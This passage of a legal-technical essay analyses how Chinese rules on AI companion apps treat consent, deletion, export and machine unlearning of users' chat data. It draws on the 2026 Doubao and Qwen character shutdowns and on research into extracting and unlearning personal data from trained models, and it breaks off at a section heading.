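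Opt-in can also fail to protect users. If every app shows a request on first opening, many people will tap whatever makes it go away, and a provider can keep testing the wording until enough of them tap "Allow". The provider could then hold many formal consents that are little better evidence of what users want than a default setting was. Rules on equally prominent buttons and repeat requests would reduce this problem but not remove it.

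Still, the case for asking users for consent is stronger for companions than for most software. Even critics of the draft expected companion users to refuse, which is a reason to ask them. Asking also gives companies a reason to explain what users would gain. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at the consultancy CCID, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that the Measures would raise compliance costs but push companies to think about their products instead of their traffic. He was speaking of the rules in general, but his point also applies to training, because a provider that needs consent has to offer a companion that users trust with their conversations.

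The Measures therefore assign the burden correctly for sensitive conversations, but the agencies' choice for ordinary ones is defensible only where a provider can reliably tell the two apart.

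## Deleting and copying a chat history

A provider still has a user's conversations after she withdraws consent to training. To remove them, she can use the option in Article 16 of the Measures to copy or delete interaction data. In City-Yuwa's translation, the article does not require her to give a reason.

The provision is one sentence long and sets no deadline for deletion or file format for copies. It doesn't mention backups, or notes and scores that the provider has derived from a chat. It also doesn't define deletion, so a provider might claim to comply by hiding a thread from the user's screen.

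Other rules fill some of these gaps. The 2023 regulation on generative AI, in a translation hosted by the legal database CYRILLA, requires providers to handle requests to copy or delete personal information in a timely way, but again sets no deadline in days. The recommended privacy standard GB/T 35273-2020 gives organisations 30 days to answer a request. It defines deletion as removing information from the systems used for everyday business functions, so that nobody can retrieve or access it there. By that definition, a conversation that survives only in an offline backup could count as deleted, but a hidden conversation that the companion can still search could not.

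### When the PIPL requires deletion

PIPL Article 47 requires a provider to delete personal information on its own initiative in five situations, and lets the person demand deletion if the provider hasn't acted:

- The provider has achieved its purpose, can't achieve it, or no longer needs the information for it.
- The provider stops offering the product or service, or the retention period ends.
- The person withdraws consent.
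- The provider has handled the information in breach of the law or of an agreement.
- Another law or administrative regulation requires deletion.

Article 16 of the Measures gives users a stronger right to delete chat records than Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law does. A user can delete last night's conversation even if the service is still running and the provider would find the conversation useful for later replies. Article 47 covers more kinds of data, because it applies to all personal information. That includes a memory note, whether or not the note counts as "interaction data". Once the user has deleted the chat the note came from, the provider will struggle to explain why it needs the note.

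Article 47 lets a provider keep information it would otherwise have to delete if a retention period set by a law or administrative regulation hasn't ended, or if deletion is technically hard to achieve. The provider must then stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures, so it can't use a stored conversation to write replies, score the user's mood, choose advertisements or train a model.

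The PIPL doesn't define "technically hard", and providers have an incentive to interpret the term broadly. The exception is better suited to backups. It should rarely apply to live systems, because a provider that can find a memory note to use in a reply can also find it to delete it.

Freezing only works if the provider can find the data. If it has stripped the account numbers from its training excerpts and kept no link to the original chats, it can't delete or stop using a particular user's excerpt without discarding the whole set.

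### Logs and safety records

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and Article 10 of the Measures also obliges companion providers to keep logs as the law requires. Because a law sets this retention period, Article 47 lets a provider keep the logs after a user deletes a chat.

The six-month log rule conflicts with deletion less than it appears to, because network logs exist to record how a system is running and what security events occur. For a companion app, that means entries such as which account connected, when, and from which internet address, none of which require the text of the conversation. A provider that writes whole messages into its server logs has created the conflict itself, and the rule is a poor excuse for keeping messages the user has deleted. Six months is also only the minimum, and after that the provider needs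 its own reason to keep the logs.

It is less clear whether a provider must delete safety records. Article 24 of the Measures requires a provider that finds a major safety risk in its service to act, for example by restricting functions, and to keep the relevant records, but it doesn't say for how long. Because the Measures rank below laws and administrative regulations, this duty doesn't clearly trigger the exception in PIPL Article 47. The provider would have to argue instead that it still needs the record to meet a legal duty, which is a separate ground for processing under PIPL Article 13. That argument is stronger for a short note of what happened and what staff did about it than for a full transcript.

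Providers also have a selfish reason to keep transcripts. If a user harms himself a week after deleting a conversation, the provider will want to prove that it intervened. His family may want the same transcript to prove that the companion encouraged him. Complete deletion destroys the evidence for both sides. The most defensible compromise is probably to keep a minimal incident record with an expiry date, store it where the companion can't access it, and tell the user, when he deletes the chat, that this record remains.

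### One deleted conversation

In a hypothetical case, a man tells his AI companion that he has lost 200,000 yuan of his family's savings on online betting. The app flags a serious financial loss, and the provider contacts his sister, who is his emergency contact, as Article 13 of the Measures requires. The next day he deletes the conversation. The provider then has to deal with the deletion in at least seven places.

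| Place | What the provider should do | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Visible chat | Remove his messages and the companion's replies from every device | The thread comes back when he signs in on a new phone |
| Server log | Erase the message text and keep only connection records | A support worker can still quote him |
| Memory summary | Delete the note about betting, or rewrite the summary without it | The companion asks whether he has told his wife yet |
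| Search index | Remove the entry and the text stored with it | The companion raises the betting when he mentions money |
| Emotion and risk labels | Delete the scores and keep a minimal incident record | The app goes on treating him as a gambler, or an export of his data includes the score |
| Backup | Let the copy expire, and repeat the deletion after any restoration | The conversation reappears after an outage |
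| Queued training set | Remove the excerpt before the next training run | He would see nothing, but an inspector could find the excerpt |

Memory is the hardest part to delete because a summary often combines several conversations. "He worries about money and avoids his wife" might come from the deleted chat and two earlier ones. If each note carries the codes of the chats it came from, software can rebuild the note from the two that remain. Without those codes, the provider has to guess which notes to remove or wipe the whole memory, including what came from chats the man didn't delete.

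Many systems write summaries in the background after a conversation. If a user deletes a chat at noon and the summarising job runs that night on a temporary copy, the app creates a new note about the deleted conversation. Deletion therefore has to cancel any waiting jobs and clear temporary copies, as well as remove what is already stored.

A search index may also keep more data than its operators expect. Deleting an entry from a large index of embeddings can be slow, so some systems only mark the entry as deleted and remove it when they next rebuild the index. Until then the embedding stays on the disk, and the original text may be recoverable from it. John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could recover 92 percent of short texts exactly from their embeddings. A delay of a few days before the rebuild seems reasonable if searches skip the marked entry, but never rebuilding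 the index does not.

Providers usually can't safely delete a single conversation from a backup. If the provider makes a backup every night and keeps each for 90 days, the man's confession survives for up to 90 days after he deletes it. This delay is tolerable if the provider keeps a list of deleted conversation codes, without their content, and deletes those conversations again whenever it restores a backup. A stricter design encrypts each conversation with its own key. When the user deletes the chat, the provider destroys the key, which immediately makes every backup copy unreadable as long as the backups don't contain the key.

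A provider can give each excerpt in the training queue a random code and keep the table that links codes to conversations in a separate system with few authorised users. The provider can then find an excerpt without showing account numbers to annotators and engineers, and can check the queue against its deletion list just before training starts. Removing an excerpt from the file after training doesn't change the model.

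If the companion asks about the betting a week later, that is the clearest sign the man is likely to get that the deletion failed, but it isn't proof. He may have mentioned his losses in another chat that he didn't delete, or the companion may have guessed from a remark about rent. It would be much stronger evidence if the companion brought up a detail he had mentioned only once, such as the name of the betting site. If the companion never brings up the betting, that is little evidence that the deletion worked, since the provider may still have every copy except the one the companion reads.

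### The withdrawals of July 2026

Three general assistants dropped user-made characters as the Measures took effect, which has been the largest test of these rights so far. Tencent closed Yuanbao's character feature on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. Qwen had stopped users from creating new characters by 1 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *千问功能重大调整，不再支持用户创建智能体* (2026). ByteDance announced the withdrawal of Doubao's feature on the evening of 3 July, and Alibaba followed with a dated notice for Qwen the next day.

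The only published count of Doubao's characters dates from 2024, when ByteDance said users had built more than 8 million. The app then had 26 million monthly users, less than a tenth as many as in the summer of 2026.

A ByteDance employee told Economic Observer's *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (2026) that the Measures were the direct cause. The company couldn't review so many scattered characters to the new standard, and some users had turned ordinary tools into partners, for example by having a romance with a character meant for speaking practice. But Doubao's notice cited a product adjustment, and Qwen's cited upgrades and maintenance.

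Press accounts disagree about what Qwen's users could keep. TechNode (2026) reported that both Doubao and Qwen would leave histories readable until 15 October, while The Next Web wrote that Qwen gave its users nothing. Qwen's notice, as reproduced in IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026), contradicts both reports, because it offered an export function but no access after the closure. Beijing Business Today's *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (2026) also describes the export function. The table compares Qwen's terms with those in Doubao's notice, as reported in 第一财经's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026).

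| | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Companion characters stop | 15 July | 10 July |
| History readable afterwards | Until 15 October | No |
| Ways to save it | Screenshots, or sharing as text | Copying, screenshots, or an "export conversation" button |
| What happens to the data | The company handles it under the privacy policy | The company deletes it in line with the law |

Some of the confusion probably comes from Qwen's two closing dates. According to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026), Qwen's humanlike and user-made characters ended on 10 July and all its other agents on 15 July, the same day Doubao's ended.

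Qwen had the better export tool but gave users much less time to use it. A user who read the notice on 4 July had six days to update the app, open each character and save the conversation. Someone who was travelling or ill that week could have lost all their conversations. Doubao's users had three months after the closure, but saving their chats took far more work. Article 20 of the Measures requires notice before a service ends but sets no minimum period, so a week's warning could satisfy it.

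Reports also conflict on whether Doubao users could move a character to Maoxiang. Economic Observer reported that some data could move but the memory of past conversations couldn't. According to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), Doubao's notice mentioned only that users could create new characters there. Most people who "migrated" a character seem to have had to recreate it from its old description.

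### After 15 October

Some reports, such as *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), said that ByteDance would permanently delete the data at the October deadline. In Doubao's notice, ByteDance said only that it would handle the data under its privacy policy and that users would no longer be able to view or restore it inside Doubao. Both statements could be true even if ByteDance kept the records and hid them from users.

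The PIPL requires more than the notice promised. Once the saving period was over, ByteDance no longer needed conversations with characters that no longer ran, so the first ground for deletion in Article 47 applied. This was true even though ByteDance could argue that it hadn't stopped offering a service, since Doubao itself continued. It should then have deleted or anonymised the records, except for any it had a separate legal ground to keep, and a privacy policy can't lower that standard.

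There seems to be no public account of what ByteDance did. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), written the day before the deadline, described the deletion as upcoming. Former users can't check by opening the app, because it would look the same whether their chats were erased or only hidden. They can ask ByteDance whether it still holds their conversations and request a copy, since the PIPL's right to consult personal information still applies after a feature is shut down.

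### Users who wanted their records kept

The deletion right addresses the danger of data being kept, but most public complaints were about losing it. A high-school student who uses the name Ruirui told Economic Observer that she had talked for more than 200 days to a character based on a singer she liked. Classmates had mocked her for a leg condition, and her one basic instruction to the character was not to look down on her. Other users asked to pay to keep their characters. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reported the argument that checking users' real names would have protected minors without closing the feature to adults.

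In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a woman surnamed Chen described a Doubao character she had modelled on her former boyfriend. She and the character had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. After the closure she joined a rights-protection group, tried Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on another platform, but it never felt the same. She also said the chatting had become an addiction and had made her cling to the past. Journalists found these few interviewees because they were upset, and Ma and Zhang noted that reactions on Weibo were mixed, so the interviews don't show how common such grief was.

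爱范儿 explains that a saved log is a poor substitute for the character because it records what the character said but can't produce new replies. Doubao users who rebuilt their characters elsewhere found that the voice, reasoning and memory were different. The article compares this with the 2023 closure of Soulmate, a companion app. The communication scholar Jaime Banks questioned 58 Soulmate users, some of whom described the loss as a kind of death. One had staged a last scene in which the couple sat on a sofa holding hands until the servers shut down.

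When a companion service closes, some users regret what they typed and want it deleted quickly, while others want to keep their intimate chats so they can reread them and hold on to the relationship. A single deletion date can't suit both groups. The company could instead let each user choose between immediate deletion and a download, and set a fixed deletion date only for those who don't answer. The two interests conflict much less while a service is running. A provider needs the same inventory of chats, notes and settings to delete a user's data as it does to give the user a copy.

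Chen had uploaded recordings of her former boyfriend's voice and details of his background and personality. His voice may count as biometric information, which is sensitive under the PIPL. The law exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, so Chen may have done nothing wrong, but the exemption doesn't extend to ByteDance. Nothing suggests that anyone asked the former boyfriend whether he wanted a character based on him, and his interest in not having one competed with Chen's wish to keep it.

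The Measures require only the advance notice. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should also give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. 爱范儿 describes a similar proposal from researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who want developers to design an ending for companion apps as deliberately as they design sign-up and subscriptions.

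### Whether screenshots amount to a copy

Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to let users copy their chat history, so The Next Web was wrong to write that the Measures give users no right to take their data out. But Article 16 may not have helped users of Qwen's and Doubao's companions. Qwen's closed five days before the Measures took effect, so the article never applied to them. Doubao's stopped on the day the Measures took effect, and ByteDance could argue that a read-only archive isn't a companion service. Both companies were still bound by PIPL Article 45, which lets people copy their personal information and requires the provider to supply it promptly on request.

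Advising users to take screenshots shouldn't satisfy either provision. The user's phone makes the image, and the provider merely doesn't block it. Screenshots are also worse than the original chat history because they are hard to search and leave out voice messages. For a long relationship, taking them requires an unreasonable amount of work. If a screen shows six messages and each screenshot takes five seconds, Chen would have needed about eight hours to save her 35,000 messages.

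Doubao's text sharing is a harder case, because ByteDance did provide that function. It could copy a 50-message conversation well enough, but the app had no way to export a whole history at once. One user told Economic Observer that she would have to scroll through tens of thousands of messages and tick them one by one. PIPL Article 50 requires a convenient way for people to exercise their rights. A tool that works only for short chats probably doesn't meet that standard, although no court appears to have ruled on the point. ByteDance could have fixed this by sending a complete file to anyone who asked.

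Qwen's export button came closest to what Article 16 seems meant to provide, but it exported chats with only one AI character at a time, and users had to open a separate page to copy the settings they had written. A full copy would include both sides of the conversation with dates, any voice messages and images, the character's description, and the memory notes. The notes should be included because they are also personal information and might show the user what the app had inferred about her.

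None of this entitles her to a working character. PIPL Article 45 does let people ask a provider to transfer their information to another one. Under the State Council's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, the provider must offer a way to do this if four conditions hold:

- It can verify who is asking.
- The person agreed to provide the information, or the provider collected it under a contract.
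- The transfer is technically feasible.
- The transfer doesn't harm anyone else's lawful rights.

Ruirui's chats and her instruction to the character could meet these conditions. The recordings of Chen's former boyfriend might not meet the last one. The right covers personal information but not the model that generated the replies, so even after a perfect transfer, the new app would have to imitate the old character from the transferred records.

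If a user can export two years of confessions in ten seconds, so can a violent husband who picks up her unlocked phone. The provider should ask for a password or a face check before it creates the file, notify the user on her other devices, and make the download link expire. Those checks add perhaps a minute, which is reasonable for such a sensitive file. The risk does not justify making her tick each message she wants to copy.

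## Removing deleted conversations from a trained model

The man who lost 200,000 yuan on betting deleted his conversation the next day, while the excerpt was still waiting in a training queue. If he had consented to training and waited three months to delete it, the provider might already have released a model trained on his confession. Even if the provider then erased every stored copy, his words might still affect what the model writes. In *机器遗忘综述*, a survey of machine unlearning, Li Zitong, Meng Xiaofeng and colleagues (2025) explain that removing data from the training set is not enough, because a model that has already learned from it still contains information about the user.

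### Whether the deletion right reaches the weights

The Measures let users delete interaction data but don't mention model weights. Under PIPL Article 15, withdrawing consent leaves earlier training lawful, but that doesn't necessarily allow the provider to keep the model unchanged. The PIPL counts storage as processing, and Article 47 requires a provider to delete personal information when the user withdraws consent. If the weights contain a user's personal information, the provider is still storing it after the user withdraws consent.

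Chinese scholars disagree about what the provider must then do. Article 47 excuses a provider from deletion that is technically hard, but Mo (2025), in *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models*, argues that language models shouldn't get this exemption. Mo would limit it to cases where existing technology can't delete the information, or can do so only at unreasonable cost, and thinks methods for deleting information from models are improving too fast for them to qualify. But where a provider can't physically erase the information, Mo would accept "logical erasure", meaning that the model can no longer output it.

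Another Chinese law article, *没有删除,只能遗忘* ("No deletion, only forgetting"), starts from the view that deletion from a large model may be objectively impossible. It relies on the exemption that Mo rejects, under which a provider that can't delete must still take "necessary security protection measures". The article would read this phrase to include measures equivalent to deletion. It combines this reading with the PIPL's presumption of fault, so a provider would have to prove that it had done enough.

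Under both approaches, a model would be acceptable if it never revealed the man's losses, even if some trace of them remained in the weights. Mo's is stricter because the provider would have to consider real erasure first. No Chinese court appears to have ruled on the question. According to Xinhua, Singapore's privacy regulator said in July 2026 guidance that people keep their rights to consult and correct data used to develop generative AI, but acknowledged that deleting information already in a model is still technically challenging.

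The provider's position is weaker if it trained on the user's conversation without the separate consent it needed. Article 15 protects only processing that took place before a user withdrew consent, and this user never gave it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how regulators and private plaintiffs in the United States have increasingly asked for "model deletion" in such cases, which requires a company to destroy both the wrongly used data and the models it built with that data. Neither the PIPL nor the Measures expressly provides for this remedy. Destroying a model because of one conversation among millions would be disproportionate, but the remedy is easier to defend against a provider that never asked any of its users for consent.

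### What a trained model can reveal

Whether the weights contain someone's personal information depends partly on whether anyone can extract it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) adopts a definition from earlier work, under which a passage is extractable if some opening text makes the model likely to produce the rest. Given the opening "My husband doesn't know about the", a model that has memorised a user's conversation might continue with that user's secret, while a model that has only learned how such confessions usually go would produce something generic.

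Models memorise more when they are larger and when their training data is repetitive, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Companion data can be very repetitive. If the app adds a memory note about the man's gambling to every prompt and the provider trains on those prompts, the same fact may appear in hundreds of examples.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested a situation close to this one. The researchers extended real medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer chats, in which invented users asked for help with tasks such as editing an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned models on these chats and tried to recover the invented users' details. The attacker knew a user's name and, in some tests, also had the rest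 of the record with personal details removed. The attack compared the probabilities the model assigned to different answers and produced a ranked list. The table gives the share of attempts in which the right answer was among the top 50, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the medical chats.

| Detail | What the attacker knew | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Name | 7.9% | 15.9% |
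| Email address | Name and redacted record | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| City | Name | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| City | Name and redacted record | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Date of birth | Name | 0% | 0.2% |
| Date of birth | Name and redacted record | 0% | 2.6% |

The first column of percentages is above zero because some details are easy to guess. For example, an email address often contains the person's name. The increase after fine-tuning came from the chats.

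These rates are modest for an attacker who gets 50 guesses and can't tell which is right. The attack also needs the model's probabilities for each word, which a consumer app doesn't show. But the provider's own staff can see them, and someone who already suspects a particular answer needs far fewer guesses. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the user's symptoms and only five guesses, fine-tuning made no clear difference to the success rate for email addresses in a 3-billion-weight model, but raised it by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight model and by 13.8 points in one twice as large.

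The researchers put the personal details in the chatbot's replies, which are what a model normally learns to write in fine-tuning. This makes their test harsher than the conditions many chatbots face, but not companions, which constantly repeat what users have told them. For example, a companion that asks "Have you told your sister about the betting yet?" is repeating the user's confession in its reply.

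More reassuringly, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, were highly resistant to extraction. But Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used LoRA to make two models memorise the details of 400 fictional people perfectly. The risk probably depends more on how often the model sees a fact in training than on the training method.

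Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to extract its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered data from the later stages of training by giving models the hidden markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. Users of a closed service can't freely insert these markers, so the attack as designed works only on open models. A provider also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it can't remove a conversation from those copies.

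Reporters at Southern Metropolis Daily wrote that they had led some mainstream models to reconstruct users' real identities over several turns. The newspaper didn't name the models or describe the conversations, so it is hard to tell whether the information came from training data or from clues in the chat.

### Leaving the conversation out of the next version

The cheapest response is to erase the excerpt and keep it out of future training. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams generally handle erasure requests this way. They delete the source data wherever the company stores it, exclude the person from later training and fine-tuning, and leave existing models unchanged.

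It takes little more than checking a list before each run, but the provider can promise only that it won't train on the excerpt again. The current model stays as it is, and the next one may retain what it learned, because many companies build a new version by continuing to train the old one. The man's confession could still influence version 9 even though it was only in the data for version 8.

A conversation can also affect later models indirectly. If the man's excerpt helped train a reward model, it affects any chat model trained with that reward model's scores, even if the excerpt was not in the chat model's own training data. It can also affect later models through invented dialogues that a model generated from it. An exclusion list that covers only the original excerpts will exclude neither the reward model nor the invented dialogues.

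### Retraining without the conversation

Retraining from scratch gives the strongest guarantee. The provider starts with a model that never learned from the deleted conversation and trains it on the remaining data. The new model contains nothing from that conversation unless its other training data repeats or derives from it.

Fully retraining the largest models after each deletion request would be prohibitively expensive. But a companion provider can usually fine-tune a general model that someone else trained on other text, so it only has to go back to that model and repeat the fine-tuning. If it already releases a new version every month, it could start each one from the general model and include only conversations that users still allow it to use. A deleted conversation would then disappear from the live model within a month or two. The provider would have to repeat some fine-tuning each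 time, but Meta's finding that older conversations quickly lose their training value makes this more practical, since the provider wouldn't have to repeat years of training on old chats.

The guarantee fails if the old model remains in use, whether as a fallback, as the running version for some customers or as a source of training examples for its replacement. The provider also has to delete old checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.

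*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system meant to avoid repeating the whole training run. The system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at each step. When someone asks for deletion, it returns to the last checkpoint before that person's data first appeared and replays the rest of the training, leaving blanks in place of the deleted examples. All 2.8 billion weights in the replayed model exactly matched those from a separate run without the deleted examples.

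The replay saved almost no time because it had to start before the earliest deleted example. Deleting a random 5 percent of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. If *m* deleted examples lie at random points in a single pass through the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1). Deleting one example therefore means repeating half of the run on average, and deleting 20, which a single talkative user could easily supply, means repeating about 95 percent. If the provider goes through the data several times, as is common in fine-tuning, every example appears in the first pass and the saving almost disappears.

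Where the deleted data falls in the training run matters more than how much of it there is. When the deleted examples were all late in the run, Abdullah X had to replay only 41 percent of it. A provider could therefore put the conversations it expects to have to delete at the end of training. His method works only if the provider planned for it before training, and he tested it on single processors, whereas large companies train on many.

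### Training in shards

Sharded training limits how much of the model a conversation can affect. The best-known version is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The provider divides its data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs into one answer, for example by voting. When a user deletes a conversation, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This removes the conversation as completely as full retraining would, because the other models were never trained on it.

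Suppose a provider has 20 shards and keeps all of each user's conversations in one randomly chosen shard. A particular shard has a 95 percent chance of not containing a particular user. If *k* users ask for deletion, the chance that it contains none of them is 0.95^*k*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

20(1 − 0.95^*k*)

| Users who delete | Expected shards to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
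|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 14 | 10.2 | 51% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

An app with a million users would probably receive 30 deletion requests in a single morning. If the provider handles them together, it has to retrain about 16 of its 20 shards and loses most of the saving. Handling them one at a time would be worse, because 30 separate retrainings of one shard take as much computation as training the whole system one and a half times.

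The calculation also depends on the provider keeping each user's conversations in one shard. If the provider scattered excerpts across shards at random, *k* would be the number of deleted excerpts instead of the number of users, and deleting one person's 30 excerpts would require retraining about 16 shards.

Using more shards reduces the share of models that must be retrained, but it also leaves each model less data to learn from, which can lower accuracy. With 200 shards, deletion requests from 30 users would affect about 28 shards, or 14 percent, and each model would learn from just 0.5 percent of the data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) found that, on three small prediction tasks, going from 5 shards to 200 reduced accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points and cut the time to retrain one shard by at least four-fifths. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the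 field, notes that the provider also has more models to train and maintain.

The loss of accuracy might be tolerable, but running the models is a bigger problem for companions. Twenty small classifiers can vote on whether a film review is positive, but 20 language models would all have to run for every word of a reply, using roughly 20 times the computation of one. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models because it needs too much computation and memory. A provider could reduce the computation by sharing one general model and training a small add-on for each shard, or even for each user. Deleting a user's personal add-on would remove everything it had learned from her, without any retraining. But her add-on couldn't improve the companion for other users, and that improvement is the main reason companies train on conversations.

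Another approach is to put the data that users are likely to delete in the same few shards. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, grouped examples partly by how strongly each one affected the model. With 10 shards, a typical deletion request affected two to five of them, compared with eight or nine under random placement. Unlearning still took about as long as with ordinary SISA, from 6.7 percent less time to 6.4 percent more. The tests used small models that classify images and film reviews, so they are weak evidence of what a language model would need. A companion provider would also have to predict which users will delete their chats.

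S K and colleagues also let the retrained models learn from the outputs of the unaffected ones. This improved accuracy, but if model A learns from model B and a user later deletes data from B's shard, A may still carry some of that data's influence. They therefore retrain every model that learned from B, directly or through another model. A companion provider would need the same rule for its reward models.

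### Approximate unlearning

Because exact methods take so much computation, researchers have tried to change the finished model instead. In gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, engineers adjust the weights to make the deleted text less likely, usually while training on other data to preserve the model's general abilities. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" when someone asks about the deleted information.

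Making a trained model unlearn data takes far less computing than retraining it, but the common methods for language models don't guarantee that the information is gone. Hu and colleagues tested five methods on data about 400 fictional people. They had each model unlearn certain postcodes, birth years, blood types or social insurance numbers, then tried to recover them with full access to the model. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting. But the researchers recovered up to 97 percent of the postcodes by restricting the model's output to letters and digits and choosing the character with the lowest probability at each step.

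The trick works because gradient ascent pushes the right answer to the bottom of the model's ranking, which makes it easy to find. In a model that had never seen the postcode, nothing would push it to the bottom. Hu and colleagues tested the trick on a model trained without the deleted data and recovered nothing useful. The refusal method was simpler to defeat because it had only taught the model to decline. The researchers excluded refusals and took the most likely birth year, which cut the average error from 82 percent to 3 percent, on a scale where 100 percent means 20 or more years out.

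The postcode test covered only five people, and the attack needs access that an ordinary user doesn't have. It also works best on information with a fixed format, since nobody could reconstruct a long confession by trying letters and digits. But phone numbers and identity numbers have fixed formats, and they are among the most harmful details to leak. One of the five methods, negative preference optimisation, resisted the simple attacks better, though a wider search still found traces of the postcodes. In general, the settings that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to the model's other abilities.

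Other tests from August 2026 found weaknesses that can be exploited with less access. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three models and found all six methods vulnerable to questions that approach the information in several steps. For example, a model might refuse to name a user's illness but still recommend the right specialist. They also found that a little further training could bring back some of the removed knowledge. This is a serious problem for companion providers, because they keep fine-tuning their models on new conversations.

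*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal what it was meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. Companion AI is normally used for role-play, which a provider would not cover by testing only direct questions.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that standard tests miss damage to closely related knowledge because they mostly check unrelated subjects. If a provider made its model unlearn one woman's account of leaving a violent husband, the companion might become worse at helping other women in the same position, and a general test of the model's abilities could miss the damage.

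Engineers also need the text of a conversation to run gradient ascent on it. The provider would have to keep the text that the user asked it to delete until the unlearning was finished, and somewhat longer if it wanted to test the result.

These results weaken Mo's case for treating unlearning as deletion. Mo's test is that the model can no longer output the information, and several of the methods Hu and colleagues examined fail it. A court might accept a weaker test, such as whether an ordinary user of the app could extract the information. Even so, approximate unlearning is best used as a temporary measure until the provider can release a model retrained without the deleted conversations.

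### Output filters

A filter checks each reply before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. If the man's phone number appears, the software blocks the reply or has the model generate another. A provider can install a filter in a day. Mo includes such guardrails among the newer methods of erasure.

An output filter guarantees only that the app using it won't show text the filter recognises. Furukawa and Oprea note that filters don't prevent memorisation. Anyone who uses the model without the filter, such as an employee or another company that receives a copy, can still retrieve whatever the model memorised.

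A filter also needs a record of what to block. For a phone number, the provider can store a hash, a scrambled code that lets software recognise the number without storing it in readable form. The hash should also use a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the hash could find the number by trying every possible one. But a hash of the man's confession wouldn't match a paraphrase of it. To recognise a paraphrase, the filter would need a description of the confession, so the provider would have to keep a summary of what he asked it to delete.

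Filters for names, addresses and numbers are still worth having because they protect users immediately, but they shouldn't count as deletion under Article 47. At most they are one of the security measures the law expects when deletion is technically hard. A provider that can retrain its model at reasonable cost has no good reason to rely on them for long.

### The records that make removal possible

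For most of these options, the provider has to know which models learned from the conversation. The record for the man's excerpt might read as follows:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Excerpt code, linked to the original conversation | E-48213 |
| Consent state | Given 3 August, withdrawn 9 November |
| Dataset versions that include it | 7 and 8 |
| Models trained on those datasets | Reward model 4, chat model 12 |
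| Models that learned from those models | Chat model 13 |

For every conversation, the provider needs to record at least the consent state and the dataset version. It needs the consent state to know what to leave out of the next training run. The dates also show whether training took place before the withdrawal, which determines whether Article 15 covers it. The provider uses the dataset version to identify which models to retrain, retire or apply unlearning to. The last row is easy to forget, but it matters because chat model 13 may have learned from replies that reward model 4 scored.

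Sharded training also requires a record of each user's shard number. Replay requires the checkpoints and a record of the order of the examples and the settings at each step. Only the checkpoints take up much space. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, Abdullah X's logs came to 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint, so a provider can hardly claim that the logs are too expensive to keep.

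The records are themselves personal information as long as they can be linked to a user. After deletion, the provider should keep only the random code, the dates and the versions. It should destroy the link to the man's account once it has retired the affected models. Abdullah X similarly warns that keeping identifiers could conflict with a deletion policy, and suggests replacing them with coded markers that only someone with a key can link to the original records.

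A provider that trained a model on conversations without recording whose they were can't recover that information from the weights. Its only reliable option is to go back to a version of the model from before it used any conversations, and retrain it on those from users whose consent it can prove.

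## Children's conversations and parents' rights over them

When a user is under 14, a provider must be able to prove that a parent or other guardian has consented. The provider needs this consent to handle the child's data and, under Article 14 of the Measures, to offer the child a companion service at all. From 14, users consent to the handling of their data themselves, which is also how the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reads Chinese privacy law. Parents keep other powers until the child turns 18. The most important is a right to have the child's data deleted, which comes from a law that the Measures don't mention.

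### How the ban on virtual partners affects the data

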